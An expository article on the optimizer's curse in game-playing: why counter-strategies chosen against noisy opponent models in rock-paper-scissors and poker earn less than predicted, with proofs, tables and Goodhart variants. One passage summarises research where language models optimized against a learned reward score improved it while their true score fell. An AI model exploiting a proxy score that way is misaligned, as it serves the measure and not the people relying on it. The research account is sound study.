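# Selection bias in the predicted payoffs of counter-strategies chosen against noisy opponent models

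## Counter-strategies, opponent models and predicted payoffs

A counter-strategy is a strategy chosen to do well against a particular opponent. Card players look for counter-strategies when they study a rival's habits, and game-playing programs compute them. The player usually doesn't know exactly how the opponent plays, so they estimate a model from past games, calculate what each available strategy would earn against that model, and choose the one with the highest predicted payoff. That prediction tends to be too high. Researchers have studied this error mostly in games, especially poker, where programs can play millions of hands to measure it.

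Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Two players throw at the same time, and rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose an opponent has thrown rock 12 times, paper 10 times and scissors 8 times in 30 games. The obvious guess is that the opponent throws rock with probability 12/30 (0.400), paper with 10/30 (0.333) and scissors with 8/30 (0.267). Under this guess, the expected payoff of each reply is the chance that it wins minus the chance that it loses.

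| Reply | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.267 (scissors) | 0.333 (paper) | −0.067 |
| Paper | 0.400 (rock) | 0.267 (scissors) | +0.133 |
| Scissors | 0.333 (paper) | 0.400 (rock) | −0.067 |

On this evidence the thing to throw is paper, every time.

A strategy gives the probability of each action in each situation that a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a strategy there is three probabilities. We don't know the opponent's real strategy, σ. The opponent model, σ̂, here consists of the three observed frequencies. If we play a strategy *a*, its true payoff u(*a*, σ) is what it earns on average against the real opponent. Its predicted payoff u(*a*, σ̂) is what it would earn on average against someone who played σ̂. The table lists predicted payoffs.

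A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it, and paper is the best response to this σ̂. Mixing throws would not help, since a player who chooses at random between paper and rock gets a predicted payoff between those of always playing paper and always playing rock.

Paper's true payoff against the real opponent may be lower or higher than predicted. A player who chooses all three moves with equal probability will produce counts at least as uneven as 12, 10 and 8 in about 70% of 30-game samples. Against that player, every reply has a true payoff of 0, so the predicted +0.133 is entirely error. If the real probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, paper is worth +0.20 and the prediction is too low.

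### Hidden cards and counting

Most of the games in this literature last several moves and hide some information from each player. Kuhn poker is about the smallest example. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck of king, queen and jack. The first player may bet another chip or check, which means declining to bet. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, and the first then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

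In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the king or the jack, so the player has to act the same way in both states of the game. An information set is a group of states that the player to move cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player. A strategy has to give a probability for every action at every information set, and so does an opponent model.

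The simplest way to build the model is to repeat the rock-paper-scissors method at each information set. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes the procedure for poker. A program goes through a record of the opponent's hands and counts how often the opponent took each action at each information set. The modelled probability of an action is its count divided by the total count at that information set. The program then computes a best response to the model. The whole method is called frequentist best response.

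Take the second player in Kuhn poker, holding the queen and facing a bet. Suppose this has come up 20 times and the opponent called 5 times and folded 15. The model puts the chance of a call at 0.25. Suppose too that the opponent always calls with the king, which cannot lose. Now we are the first player and hold the jack, the worst card. Checking, and folding to any bet, loses our one chip for certain. Betting is a bluff: it wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. The opponent has the queen or the king with equal probability, so the predicted payoff of the bluff is

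½ × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2) − ½ × 2 = −0.875.

That beats −1, so the best response to the model always bluffs with the jack. If the opponent actually calls with the queen 40% of the time, the true payoff of the bluff is −1.1, and checking would lose less. The break-even calling rate is one in three, and three more calls among those 20 observations would have put the model above it.

To find a best response in a larger game, a program repeats this calculation at every information set, working back from the end of the game. At each one, it weights the possible states by how likely the deal and the modelled opponent are to lead to them, and keeps the action with the highest expected payoff.

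Counting an opponent's actions is harder in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because an observer who does not see a folded card does not know which count to increase. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives this as the main reason why modelling is harder in such games. He points out that in one-shot games against a fixed opponent, the observed frequencies converge to the true ones by the law of large numbers. No such simple argument is available when cards are hidden. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, avoid the problem by using records that show both players' cards in every hand, including the hands that end in a fold. Such records are easy to obtain when computer programs play each other, but much harder to obtain at a card table.

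They also have to choose whom the opponent plays against while they collect the data. They usually choose Probe, a simple program that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. A fold would end the hand and the observations, whereas Probe's calls and raises keep the hand going and lead the opponent into many different betting sequences.

Even so, some information sets never come up. Computing a best response requires the opponent's action probabilities there too, so both poker papers assume that the opponent always calls where there are no observations. Johanson and Bowling give no theoretical reason for this default and report only that the alternatives they had tried did far worse. The model can therefore be wrong in two ways. It contains a guess unrelated to the opponent's play where there are no observations, and its frequencies may be inaccurate estimates of the true probabilities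 where there are only a few. Information sets deep in a hand are affected most, because play seldom gets that far along any one path.

Counting over broader categories eases the shortage of observations, because each category collects them faster than its members would separately. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, work with Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They pool its information sets into 12 groups according to the round, the strength of the hand and whether the player faces a bet or raise. For the same game, the program in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses only five contexts. It tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each, and passes these rates to a neural network that chooses the reply. But pooling different kinds of hand hides any habit that the opponent shows with only one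 of them.

### Equilibrium, exploitation and exploitability

A player can also use a Nash equilibrium strategy, which requires no opponent model. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, v, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy in such a game earns at least v on average against any opponent.

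In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time, and v is 0. In Kuhn poker, v is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player.

Two measures use v as their zero point. The exploitation of an opponent by a strategy is how much more than v the strategy earns against that opponent, u(*a*, σ) − v. The exploitability of a strategy is how much less than v it earns against the opponent who is worst for it:

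exploitability of *a* = v − min u(*a*, σ′), taking the minimum over all opposing strategies σ′.

Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always throws scissors wins every game. If the real opponent matches the 30-game frequencies exactly, always throwing paper has an exploitation of 0.133. Throwing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability scores 0 on both measures.

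Ganzfried's experiments show roughly how much a player can gain by exploiting an opponent instead of playing an equilibrium strategy. He generated 100 random opponents for Kuhn poker and computed the best response to the true strategy of each. As first player, these best responses earned an average of 0.576 chips a hand, compared with 0.173 for the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent. Random opponents play badly, so the difference would be smaller against competent ones, and no real player knows the opponent's true strategy. Still, the difference is large enough to explain why people use opponent models. Caen and colleagues note that a best response can itself be highly exploitable if the model behind it is wrong.

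### Limit hold'em and its unit

The main experiments use heads-up limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means bet sizes are fixed. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards are dealt in stages. Players can fold, call or raise in each of four betting rounds, with at most four bets per round. If neither player folds, both show their cards and the better five-card hand wins the pot.

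Researchers give results in millibets per hand (mb/h; some papers write mb/g, for "per game"). A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, the fixed bet size in the first two rounds. Before the deal, one player must put in half a small bet and the other a whole one, and they swap roles each hand. A player who always folds therefore loses an average of three quarters of a small bet per hand, or 750 mb/h. A strong player can hope to win about 50 mb/h. Because the players alternate seats, the value of the game is 0 over a session, and exploitation equals average winnings.

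In the short run, such amounts are much smaller than the variation due to luck. The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about 6,000 millibets, and according to Johanson and Bowling it can take more than a million hands to establish a difference of 10 millibets per hand with 95% confidence.

The game is also very large, with 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points by the count in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). They computed a strategy for the full game so close to equilibrium that a human lifetime of play would be too short to detect the difference. This took a cluster of 200 computers and methods that did not exist at the time of the main counter-strategy experiments.

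The earlier work relied on abstraction, merging information sets whose cards should be played similarly and then solving the smaller game. Johanson and Bowling sort the cards into five classes on each of the four rounds, which gives 625 possible sequences and a game of 6.45 × 10⁹ states. A best response in that game takes about ten minutes to compute, and an equilibrium approximated to within 3 mb/h takes under ten hours.

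Merging also means that all the hands in a class share one set of counters in the model. The counters fill sooner, but the model cannot represent an opponent who plays two hands of the same class differently. A best response found in the smaller game is the best only among strategies that play merged hands the same way, and a strategy that plays them differently may do better in real hold'em.

### An opponent who does not react

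All of this assumes that the opponent's strategy σ is fixed. The opponent may randomise, and may respond differently to a raise than to a call, but uses the same probabilities in every game, whatever the counter-strategy, and does not see the counter-strategy in advance. Ganzfried calls this perhaps the simplest possible setting for opponent modelling. The assumption holds exactly for many of the programs in the poker experiments, which play from a stored table of probabilities.

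A table of fixed frequencies fits people less well. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 games each. Rock was the favourite throw of 52% of the players, paper of 34% and scissors of 15%. Such a table could capture these preferences, though *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) cautions that earlier studies disagree about the lean towards rock. But the players' throws also depended on earlier games. Many players changed their throw from one game to the next more often than expected by chance, and a statistical method using only a player's previous games predicted the next throw more than a third of the time for most players.

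A model can allow for some of that by keeping separate counts for each recent history, but this leaves less data for each one. If the history is only the opponent's previous throw, there are three possible histories, and 30 games give about ten observations of each.

If an opponent notices a run of paper and switches to scissors, the resulting loss comes from the exploitability of always throwing paper, and it would occur even if the original model had been perfect. Li and Huang guard against this by computing the worst-case loss of each candidate strategy before playing it and rejecting any that exceeds a set budget. When σ is fixed, the opponent cannot adapt, so any difference between u(*a*, σ̂) and u(*a*, σ) comes only from the difference between the model and the opponent.

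## Why the highest predicted payoff is usually too high

A sample of 30 games may overstate or understate how often an opponent throws rock, but these errors cancel out over many samples. So if a player settles on a strategy before looking at the data, its predicted payoff is right on average. The highest predicted payoff among several strategies tends to be too high, because a strategy is more likely to come top when the errors favour it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its best-known name. The paper is about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but its argument also applies to counter-strategies.

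### The inequality

The proof needs two assumptions. The model has to be unbiased: if the same opponent produced many records of the same length, the models σ̂ built from them would average out to the real strategy σ. And payoffs have to be linear in the opponent's strategy. Both hold in rock-paper-scissors, where the observed frequency of rock averages out to its true probability, and the payoff of paper is just the probability of rock minus the probability of scissors. Together they imply that for any strategy *a* fixed in advance,

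E[u(*a*, σ̂)] = u(*a*, σ),

where E stands for the average over all the records that the opponent might have produced.

Let *b* be the best response to the real strategy σ. The player cannot compute *b*, and instead chooses *c*, the best response to the model σ̂. The choice of *c* depends on the data and so changes from one record to the next, while *b* stays the same. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which for counter-strategies runs as follows.

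1. On every record, *c* has the highest predicted payoff, so u(*c*, σ̂) ≥ u(*b*, σ̂).
2. Now average over records. Because *b* is fixed, its prediction averages out to its true payoff, so E[u(*c*, σ̂)] ≥ u(*b*, σ).
3. No strategy earns more than *b* against the real opponent, so u(*b*, σ) ≥ u(*c*, σ) on every record, and therefore on average.

Putting the steps together:

E[u(*c*, σ̂)] ≥ u(*b*, σ) ≥ E[u(*c*, σ)].

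The left term is the average of the highest predicted payoff, the middle term is the highest true payoff, and the right term is the average true payoff of the chosen strategy. Smith and Winkler call the difference between the left and right terms the expected disappointment. The middle term divides this difference into two parts. The first, E[u(*c*, σ̂)] − u(*b*, σ), is how much the average prediction exceeds what even the best response could earn. The second, u(*b*, σ) − E[u(*c*, σ)], is the average money lost by playing *c* instead of *b*.

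In the Kuhn poker example, a player holding the jack faces an opponent who calls with the queen 40% of the time. Checking is worth −1 whatever the model contains, and the true value of bluffing is −1.1. A player with only 20 observations will bluff if they include six calls or fewer, as a quarter of all records do. In those records, the predicted payoff of the bluff averages −0.891. Over all records, the best predicted payoff averages −0.973, the best true payoff is −1, and the chosen action earns −1.025 on average. The prediction is therefore 0.027 chips above the best true payoff on average, and choosing the worse action loses another 0.025.

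Someone deciding whether to play the game at all needs an accurate forecast of the payoff, while someone who will play anyway cares only about choosing the right counter-strategy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment from a randomized experiment, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the regret of having picked the wrong treatment, and concludes that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker wants to reduce.

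The inequality is about averages, so a particular prediction can still be too low. Both parts are zero if *b* has the highest predicted payoff on every possible record. If another strategy sometimes beats *b* in the model, the prediction is too high on average.

Poker models meet the assumptions only approximately. The payoff of a hand depends on a product of probabilities, one for each action the opponent takes. If the model keeps a separate count at each information set, these products are correct on average, except for records in which some information set never comes up and the model uses a default guess. Pooling counts causes a second problem, because the same frequency may then enter the product twice. If the opponent raises half the time and the model has 10 observations, the square of the estimated frequency averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. Step 2 of the proof uses unbiasedness only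 for *b*, the truly best strategy, so the result still holds if the model's prediction for *b* is correct on average. If the model underestimates *b*'s payoff by enough, the highest prediction can be too low on average.

### Thirty games against a random player

The bias is easiest to calculate when the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Every reply then has a true payoff of 0, so no reply is worse than another, and the chosen reply's entire predicted payoff is overestimation.

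R, P and S are the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors in *n* observed games. The predicted payoff of paper is R − S, that of rock is S − P, and that of scissors is P − R. In a single game, paper would have scored +1, 0 or −1 with equal probability, so its score has a variance of 2/3 and its average over *n* games has a variance of 2/(3*n*). The three predictions always sum to 0, and by symmetry each pair has the same covariance.

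Once *n* is more than a handful, the central limit theorem makes the predictions close to normally distributed. It helps to find three simple normal variables with the same variances and covariances. Take independent standard normal variables Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, and subtract their mean Z̄ from each. The results add up to 0 and each has a variance of 2/3, so dividing them by √*n* reproduces the three predicted payoffs. The largest of them is

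(max Zᵢ − Z̄) / √*n*.

Z̄ averages 0. The largest of three independent standard normal variables averages 3/(2√π), or 0.846. The best predicted payoff against a random player therefore averages about

0.846/√*n*.

At 30 games this is 0.155, and at 1,000 games it is 0.027. The earlier counts of 12, 10 and 8 gave paper a predicted payoff of +0.133, which is less than a player with no habits at all would produce on average. Because of the square root, halving the bias takes four times as many games, and bringing it down to 0.01 takes more than 7,000. (The approximation fails for very small samples. After one game the model predicts a certain win, so the best predicted payoff is 1.)

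### More decision points

Now suppose that before each game both players see a light in one of K colours, all equally likely, and that the opponent may have different habits for each colour. The player keeps K separate sets of counts and looks for the best reply to each. *N* games provide about *N*/K observations per colour, so against a random opponent each best reply has a predicted payoff of about 0.846/√(*N*/K). The player meets each colour in 1/K of games, so the average predicted payoff per game is the same number, which we can write as

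0.846 √(K/*N*).

With 1,000 games and a single colour, the bias is 0.027. With 10 colours it is 0.085, and with 100 it is 0.268.

If a player fixes a reply to every colour in advance, the errors for the different colours partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the predicted payoff is 0.816/√*N* for any K, or 0.026 at 1,000 games. With 100 colours, the bias in the highest prediction is ten times this standard deviation. The search picks the reply with the highest predicted payoff for each colour separately, so the errors in the chosen strategy tend to be overestimates and no longer cancel.

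This is the main reason to expect a larger selection bias in large sequential games than in rock-paper-scissors, though the formula is only a rough guide to such games. Play reaches some information sets far more often than others, which makes the total bias smaller than an even spread would for a given K, because the poorly estimated situations also come up less often. The decisions in a poker hand also interact, and their stakes differ. When K approaches *N*, many situations have no observations, and sampling error is no longer the main problem. Still, the formula shows that pooling information sets reduces the selection bias by lowering K.

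### What sets the size of the bias

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The average overestimate grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors.

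Adding options makes less and less difference. If *m* estimates have normal errors with standard deviation *s*, their largest error averages at most *s*√(2 ln *m*), whether or not the errors are independent. But a sequential game can have very many strategies. With K colours there are 3ᴷ ways to assign a throw to each, and √(ln 3ᴷ) grows in proportion to √K. This same growth took the bias from 0.027 to 0.268.

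Options seldom have exactly equal true values. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. The figures they first published for this case were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and gave corrected figures, which are larger and fall more slowly as Δ grows. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published.

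The withdrawn figures closely match the average highest estimate minus Δ, which is the effect of the inflated forecast alone. Subtracting them from the corrected totals gives the payoff lost by choosing a worse counter-strategy.

| Δ | Inflated forecast | Worse choice | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 50% |
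| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 92% |

When the options have equal true payoffs, the player greatly overestimates the payoff of the chosen one but loses nothing by choosing it. When the true payoffs are far apart, the player nearly always chooses the best option, and its estimate has little bias. The player loses the most from mistaken choices when the true payoffs differ by about as much as the typical estimation error.

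So far the errors have been independent. An error shared by all the estimates moves them together, so it doesn't change which is highest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the player picks an overestimated option whenever there is one. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. For equally good options with equal normal errors, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ).

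Shared errors are common in poker. For example, a model that overstates how often the opponent folds will overrate every bluff. This has little effect on the choice among bluffs but a large effect on the choice between bluffing and checking. In rock-paper-scissors, the errors in any two moves' predicted payoffs have a correlation of −1/2, since an accidental excess of rock makes paper look better and scissors worse. The bias is therefore 0.846/√*n*, compared with 0.691/√*n* if the errors were independent.

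Estimates also differ in how noisy they are, and options with noisier estimates are chosen too often. If ten options are equally good, but the error in one estimate has three times the standard deviation of the others, that option will have the highest estimate about three times in ten instead of one time in ten. In poker, the same problem affects lines of play that lead into rarely visited information sets, where a few lucky observations can make the predicted profit large.

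### The regressional Goodhart effect

The same bias appears in the literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of the law. In the regressional form, the measure equals the true goal plus normally distributed noise. A high score then usually reflects both a good value of the goal and a large positive error, so the goal's true value is lower than the score. They regard this form as the most fundamental of the four and as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat it as another name for the optimizer's curse.

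There is a change of viewpoint here. The inequality held the opponent fixed and averaged over possible records. The Goodhart calculation looks at a population of candidate strategies with different true payoffs, and works out how good a candidate is likely to be, given its prediction. Let X be the true payoff of a candidate and Z the error, so that the predicted payoff is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normal, and Z averages 0, then

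E[X | X + Z = *y*] = E[X] + (*y* − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a slightly more general version of the formula for the expected true payoff given a prediction. When true payoffs and errors both average 0, the formula multiplies the prediction by the share of the variation in predictions that comes from real differences between candidates. Suppose that this holds for some poker strategies, and that their true payoffs have a standard deviation of 30 mb/h and the errors have a standard deviation of 40. The share is 900/2,500, or 0.36, so a strategy with a predicted payoff of 100 mb/h has an expected true payoff of 36, and one with a prediction of 50 has an expected true payoff of 18.

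Both forecasts are far too high, but their order is right. Under these assumptions, the expected true payoff rises with the prediction, so a player should still choose the strategy with the highest prediction but expect a lower payoff than predicted. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy makes this correction by adjusting each estimate towards a prior expectation.

Gao and colleagues used the formula as a test. They optimized language models against a learned score that imitated a second score, which they treated as the true score. As the learned score kept climbing, the true score rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, another of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types, in which optimization leads into regions where the measure no longer tracks the goal.

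### When a higher prediction stops being better

The order can hold even when the errors are not normal. If the errors are independent of the true payoffs and their probability density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, the expected true payoff never falls as the prediction rises. This is because a higher prediction never shifts the odds towards worse candidates. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all have log-concave densities.

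Demski and Garrabrant give an example outside this class. True payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A candidate with a predicted payoff of 11 almost certainly has a true payoff of 1. A candidate with a predicted payoff of −7 almost certainly has a true payoff of 3, so it is the better choice.

Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of selecting for high scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. When the sum of two independent quantities is extreme and one of them has a much heavier tail, that one is probably responsible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value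 of the selected candidates approaches the population average as the required score rises, so selection eventually does no better than picking at random. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how a true value between 0 and 1 changes as selection becomes stricter, before it reaches the limit. With exponential noise, stricter selection improves the true value up to a plateau. With heavy-tailed power-law noise, the true value first rises and then drops sharply. They estimate that in the power-law case, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the score has a 0.99 correlation with the true value.

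Payoffs predicted from opponent models in rock-paper-scissors and limit hold'em cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, because payoffs in these games have fixed limits. The error of a frequency based on many observations is also close to normal. However, a mixture of well-estimated and badly estimated strategies can still behave much like a heavy-tailed population, since nearly all the extreme predictions come from the badly estimated ones.

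An invented example shows how that can reverse the order. Half of the candidates stay in familiar situations, have a true payoff of +20 mb/h, and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 10. The other half rely on rarely observed situations, have a true payoff of −50, and have errors with a standard deviation of 100. A prediction of +30 probably belongs to a familiar strategy, and the expected true payoff is about +12. A prediction of +100 almost certainly belongs to an unfamiliar one, and the expected true payoff is −50. All the errors are normally distributed with mean 0. The reversal happens because the size of the errors is related to the true payoff, while the formula assumes the two are unrelated.

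El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages 0 and has the same variance at every true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Equal variances therefore don't guarantee that a higher predicted value means a higher expected true value.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between errors and true values more generally. If the two are jointly normal, a correlation between them changes how fast the true value rises with the score, but it still rises as long as true values vary more than errors do. When errors vary more, a strong enough negative correlation can make the true value fall as the score rises. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low true values, and the true value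 falls to its minimum as selection becomes stricter. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter.

These theorems mostly describe selection without limit, whereas a game has a finite list of strategies. They still show that, before trusting the strategies with the highest predicted payoffs, a player would want to know whether the largest errors belong to poor strategies.

### Errors that do not come from selection

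A predicted payoff can exceed the true payoff even without selection bias. Suppose the model leaves out a fee that the house charges on every hand. Every prediction is then too high by the same amount, so the player chooses the same strategy as they would with the fee included, and would find the same gap after choosing a strategy at random. Selection bias, by contrast, disappears when the strategy is fixed in advance and shrinks as observations accumulate.

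Model errors that differ between strategies are harder to classify. Pooling two kinds of hand, for instance, will overrate some counter-strategies and underrate others, however much data there is. The search then favours the overrated ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited data and no noise. The outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, then drops to zero just before the maximum dose. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin will choose the maximum dose. If the peak is at 90% of the maximum dose, the line fits well over most of the range, but at the maximum dose it predicts 95% of the peak outcome when the true outcome is zero.

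Bastani and colleagues also call this a winner's curse, with some reason, since choosing the highest prediction leads the player to the worst part of the model. But the 0.846/√*n* formula describes bias from random errors, which a second, independent record would not repeat, while an error built into the form of the model will reappear in every record.

Situations with no observations cause a similar problem. The poker models described earlier assume that the opponent always calls in these situations. If the real opponent would raise with strong hands and fold weak ones, the model overestimates the winnings of a player with a good hand, and the best response may steer play towards those situations. This is extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. The size of the error depends on how wrong the default assumption is, and recording more hands changes it only if some of them reach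 the unobserved situations.

Finally, the opponent may be deliberately misleading the player who is modeling them, which Manheim and Garrabrant class as adversarial Goodhart. Someone who knows that a rival is counting their moves could play rock more often for 30 games, then switch to scissors to beat the paper that the rival chooses based on the counts. No statistical correction for noise would help, because the counts would be an accurate record of those 30 games.

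## Poker experiments comparing payoffs against the model and the real opponent

When the opponent is a program that plays from a stored table of probabilities, researchers can measure both the predicted and the true payoff by playing the counter-strategy against the model and then against the program itself. A group at the University of Alberta ran the main poker experiments of this kind. The first measured how well best responses do against opponents other than the one they were meant for.

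### Best responses to seven programs

Johanson and colleagues applied frequentist best response, which counts an opponent's actions and responds to their frequencies, to seven programs. They usually recorded five million hands per model, though one million still gave reasonable results. PsOpti4 was an early near-equilibrium program, and PsOpti6 was a later, weaker version. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were near-equilibrium programs from a newer method. A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitative play and had very large weaknesses. Each best response played full limit hold'em against all seven programs and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy.

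The table gives winnings in mb/h. The last column averages each best response's results over all eight opponents, including the one it was meant for.

| Program modelled | CFR5 against it | Best response against it | Best response against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 |
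| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 |

Every best response beat its intended opponent by more than the equilibrium strategy did. The best response to PsOpti4 won 137 mb/h against it, well above the previous record of 75. Against other opponents, the best responses lost 42 of 49 pairings. The response to A80 lost 557 mb/h to A60, a program so weak that it loses almost three times as much to its own best response as it would by always folding.

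The same algorithm produced S1239 and S1399 in the same abstract game, and they differ only in how long it ran. Even so, the best response to S1399 won only 75 mb/h from S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106.

These losses come from using a model of the wrong opponent, not from selecting on noise. Even with an unlimited record of S1399's play, a best response to S1399 would probably do worse against S1239 than the best response to S1239. Selection bias concerns a model of the right opponent and appears as a gap between predicted and true payoffs. The cross-table contains only true payoffs, so it cannot show that gap. It does show that a best response can lose a lot when the opponent's probabilities differ slightly from the model's, as they always do when the model is built from a finite record.

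### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a more cautious counter-strategy. Suppose a player has a good model of last year's version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way. The player wants to exploit those hands without losing too much on the rest. The restricted Nash response treats this as a game of its own:

1. Choose a probability *p* that expresses trust in the model.
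2. Before each hand, let chance decide whether the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand (probability *p*) or may play freely (probability 1 − *p*). The player does not see which.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. The player's half of it is the restricted Nash response.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes the modified game as two copies of the original, with the player unable to tell which copy they are in. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0, because the opponent is always free, and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

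The earlier rock-paper-scissors record of 12 rocks, 10 papers and 8 scissors shows what happens in between. When *p* is small, the free opponent can throw enough extra paper and scissors to make all three throws equally likely overall, so the player gains nothing by leaving equilibrium. Once *p* passes 5/6, the model alone makes rock more than a third of all throws, and the free opponent can no longer even them out. The last column of the table assumes the real opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

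| *p* | Restricted Nash response | Exploitability | Predicted payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Each throw 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.33 | +0.067 | −0.033 |
| Above 0.91 | Always paper | 1 | +0.133 | −0.070 |

The middle strategy has a higher predicted payoff than a simple compromise with the same exploitability, 0.33. A player who throws paper in a third of games and plays the equilibrium strategy in the rest has a predicted payoff of only 0.044.

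Johanson and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Let *r* be a restricted Nash response with exploitability ε, for some *p* above 0. Then no strategy with exploitability of ε or less has a higher payoff against the model. The proof is short:

1. In the free hands, the opponent plays whatever is worst for *r*, so *r* earns v − ε there. Over all hands, it earns *p* u(*r*, σ̂) + (1 − *p*)(v − ε).
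2. Let *s* be any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε. Against the same opponent, *s* earns at least v − ε in the free hands, so it earns at least *p* u(*s*, σ̂) + (1 − *p*)(v − ε) overall.
3. Since *r* is a best response to that opponent's overall play, *s* cannot earn more than *r*. Cancelling the common term leaves u(*r*, σ̂) ≥ u(*s*, σ̂).

The theorem takes the model σ̂ as given. Its limit on losses holds against any opponent, because exploitability depends only on the player's own strategy, but its claim about earning the most holds only against σ̂. If the real opponent plays differently, an equally safe strategy may earn more, as the equilibrium strategy does in the last column of the table. Johanson (2016) later wrote in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that the method requires complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy and is error-prone when the model is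 built from observations.

The limit on losses also applies only to the game that the program solved. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, computed nine approximate equilibria in abstract versions of limit hold'em. In the full game, a worst-case opponent could win between 234 and 436 mb/h from these strategies.

Johanson and colleagues repeated their tournament with restricted Nash responses, choosing *p* so that each had an exploitability of about 100 mb/h. These strategies won much less from the weakest programs, for example 582 mb/h from A60 instead of 2,170. But they averaged between 43 and 78 mb/h over all eight opponents, whereas the best responses had mostly lost money. The response to S1399 now won 105 mb/h from the very similar S1239, close to the 111 won by S1239's own response.

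The restricted response's 111 mb/h is slightly more than the 106 mb/h that the full best response won from S1239, even though the best response must do at least as well against the model. The difference is small but larger than the 2 mb/h these matches could detect, and part of it may come from playing an abstract strategy in the full game.

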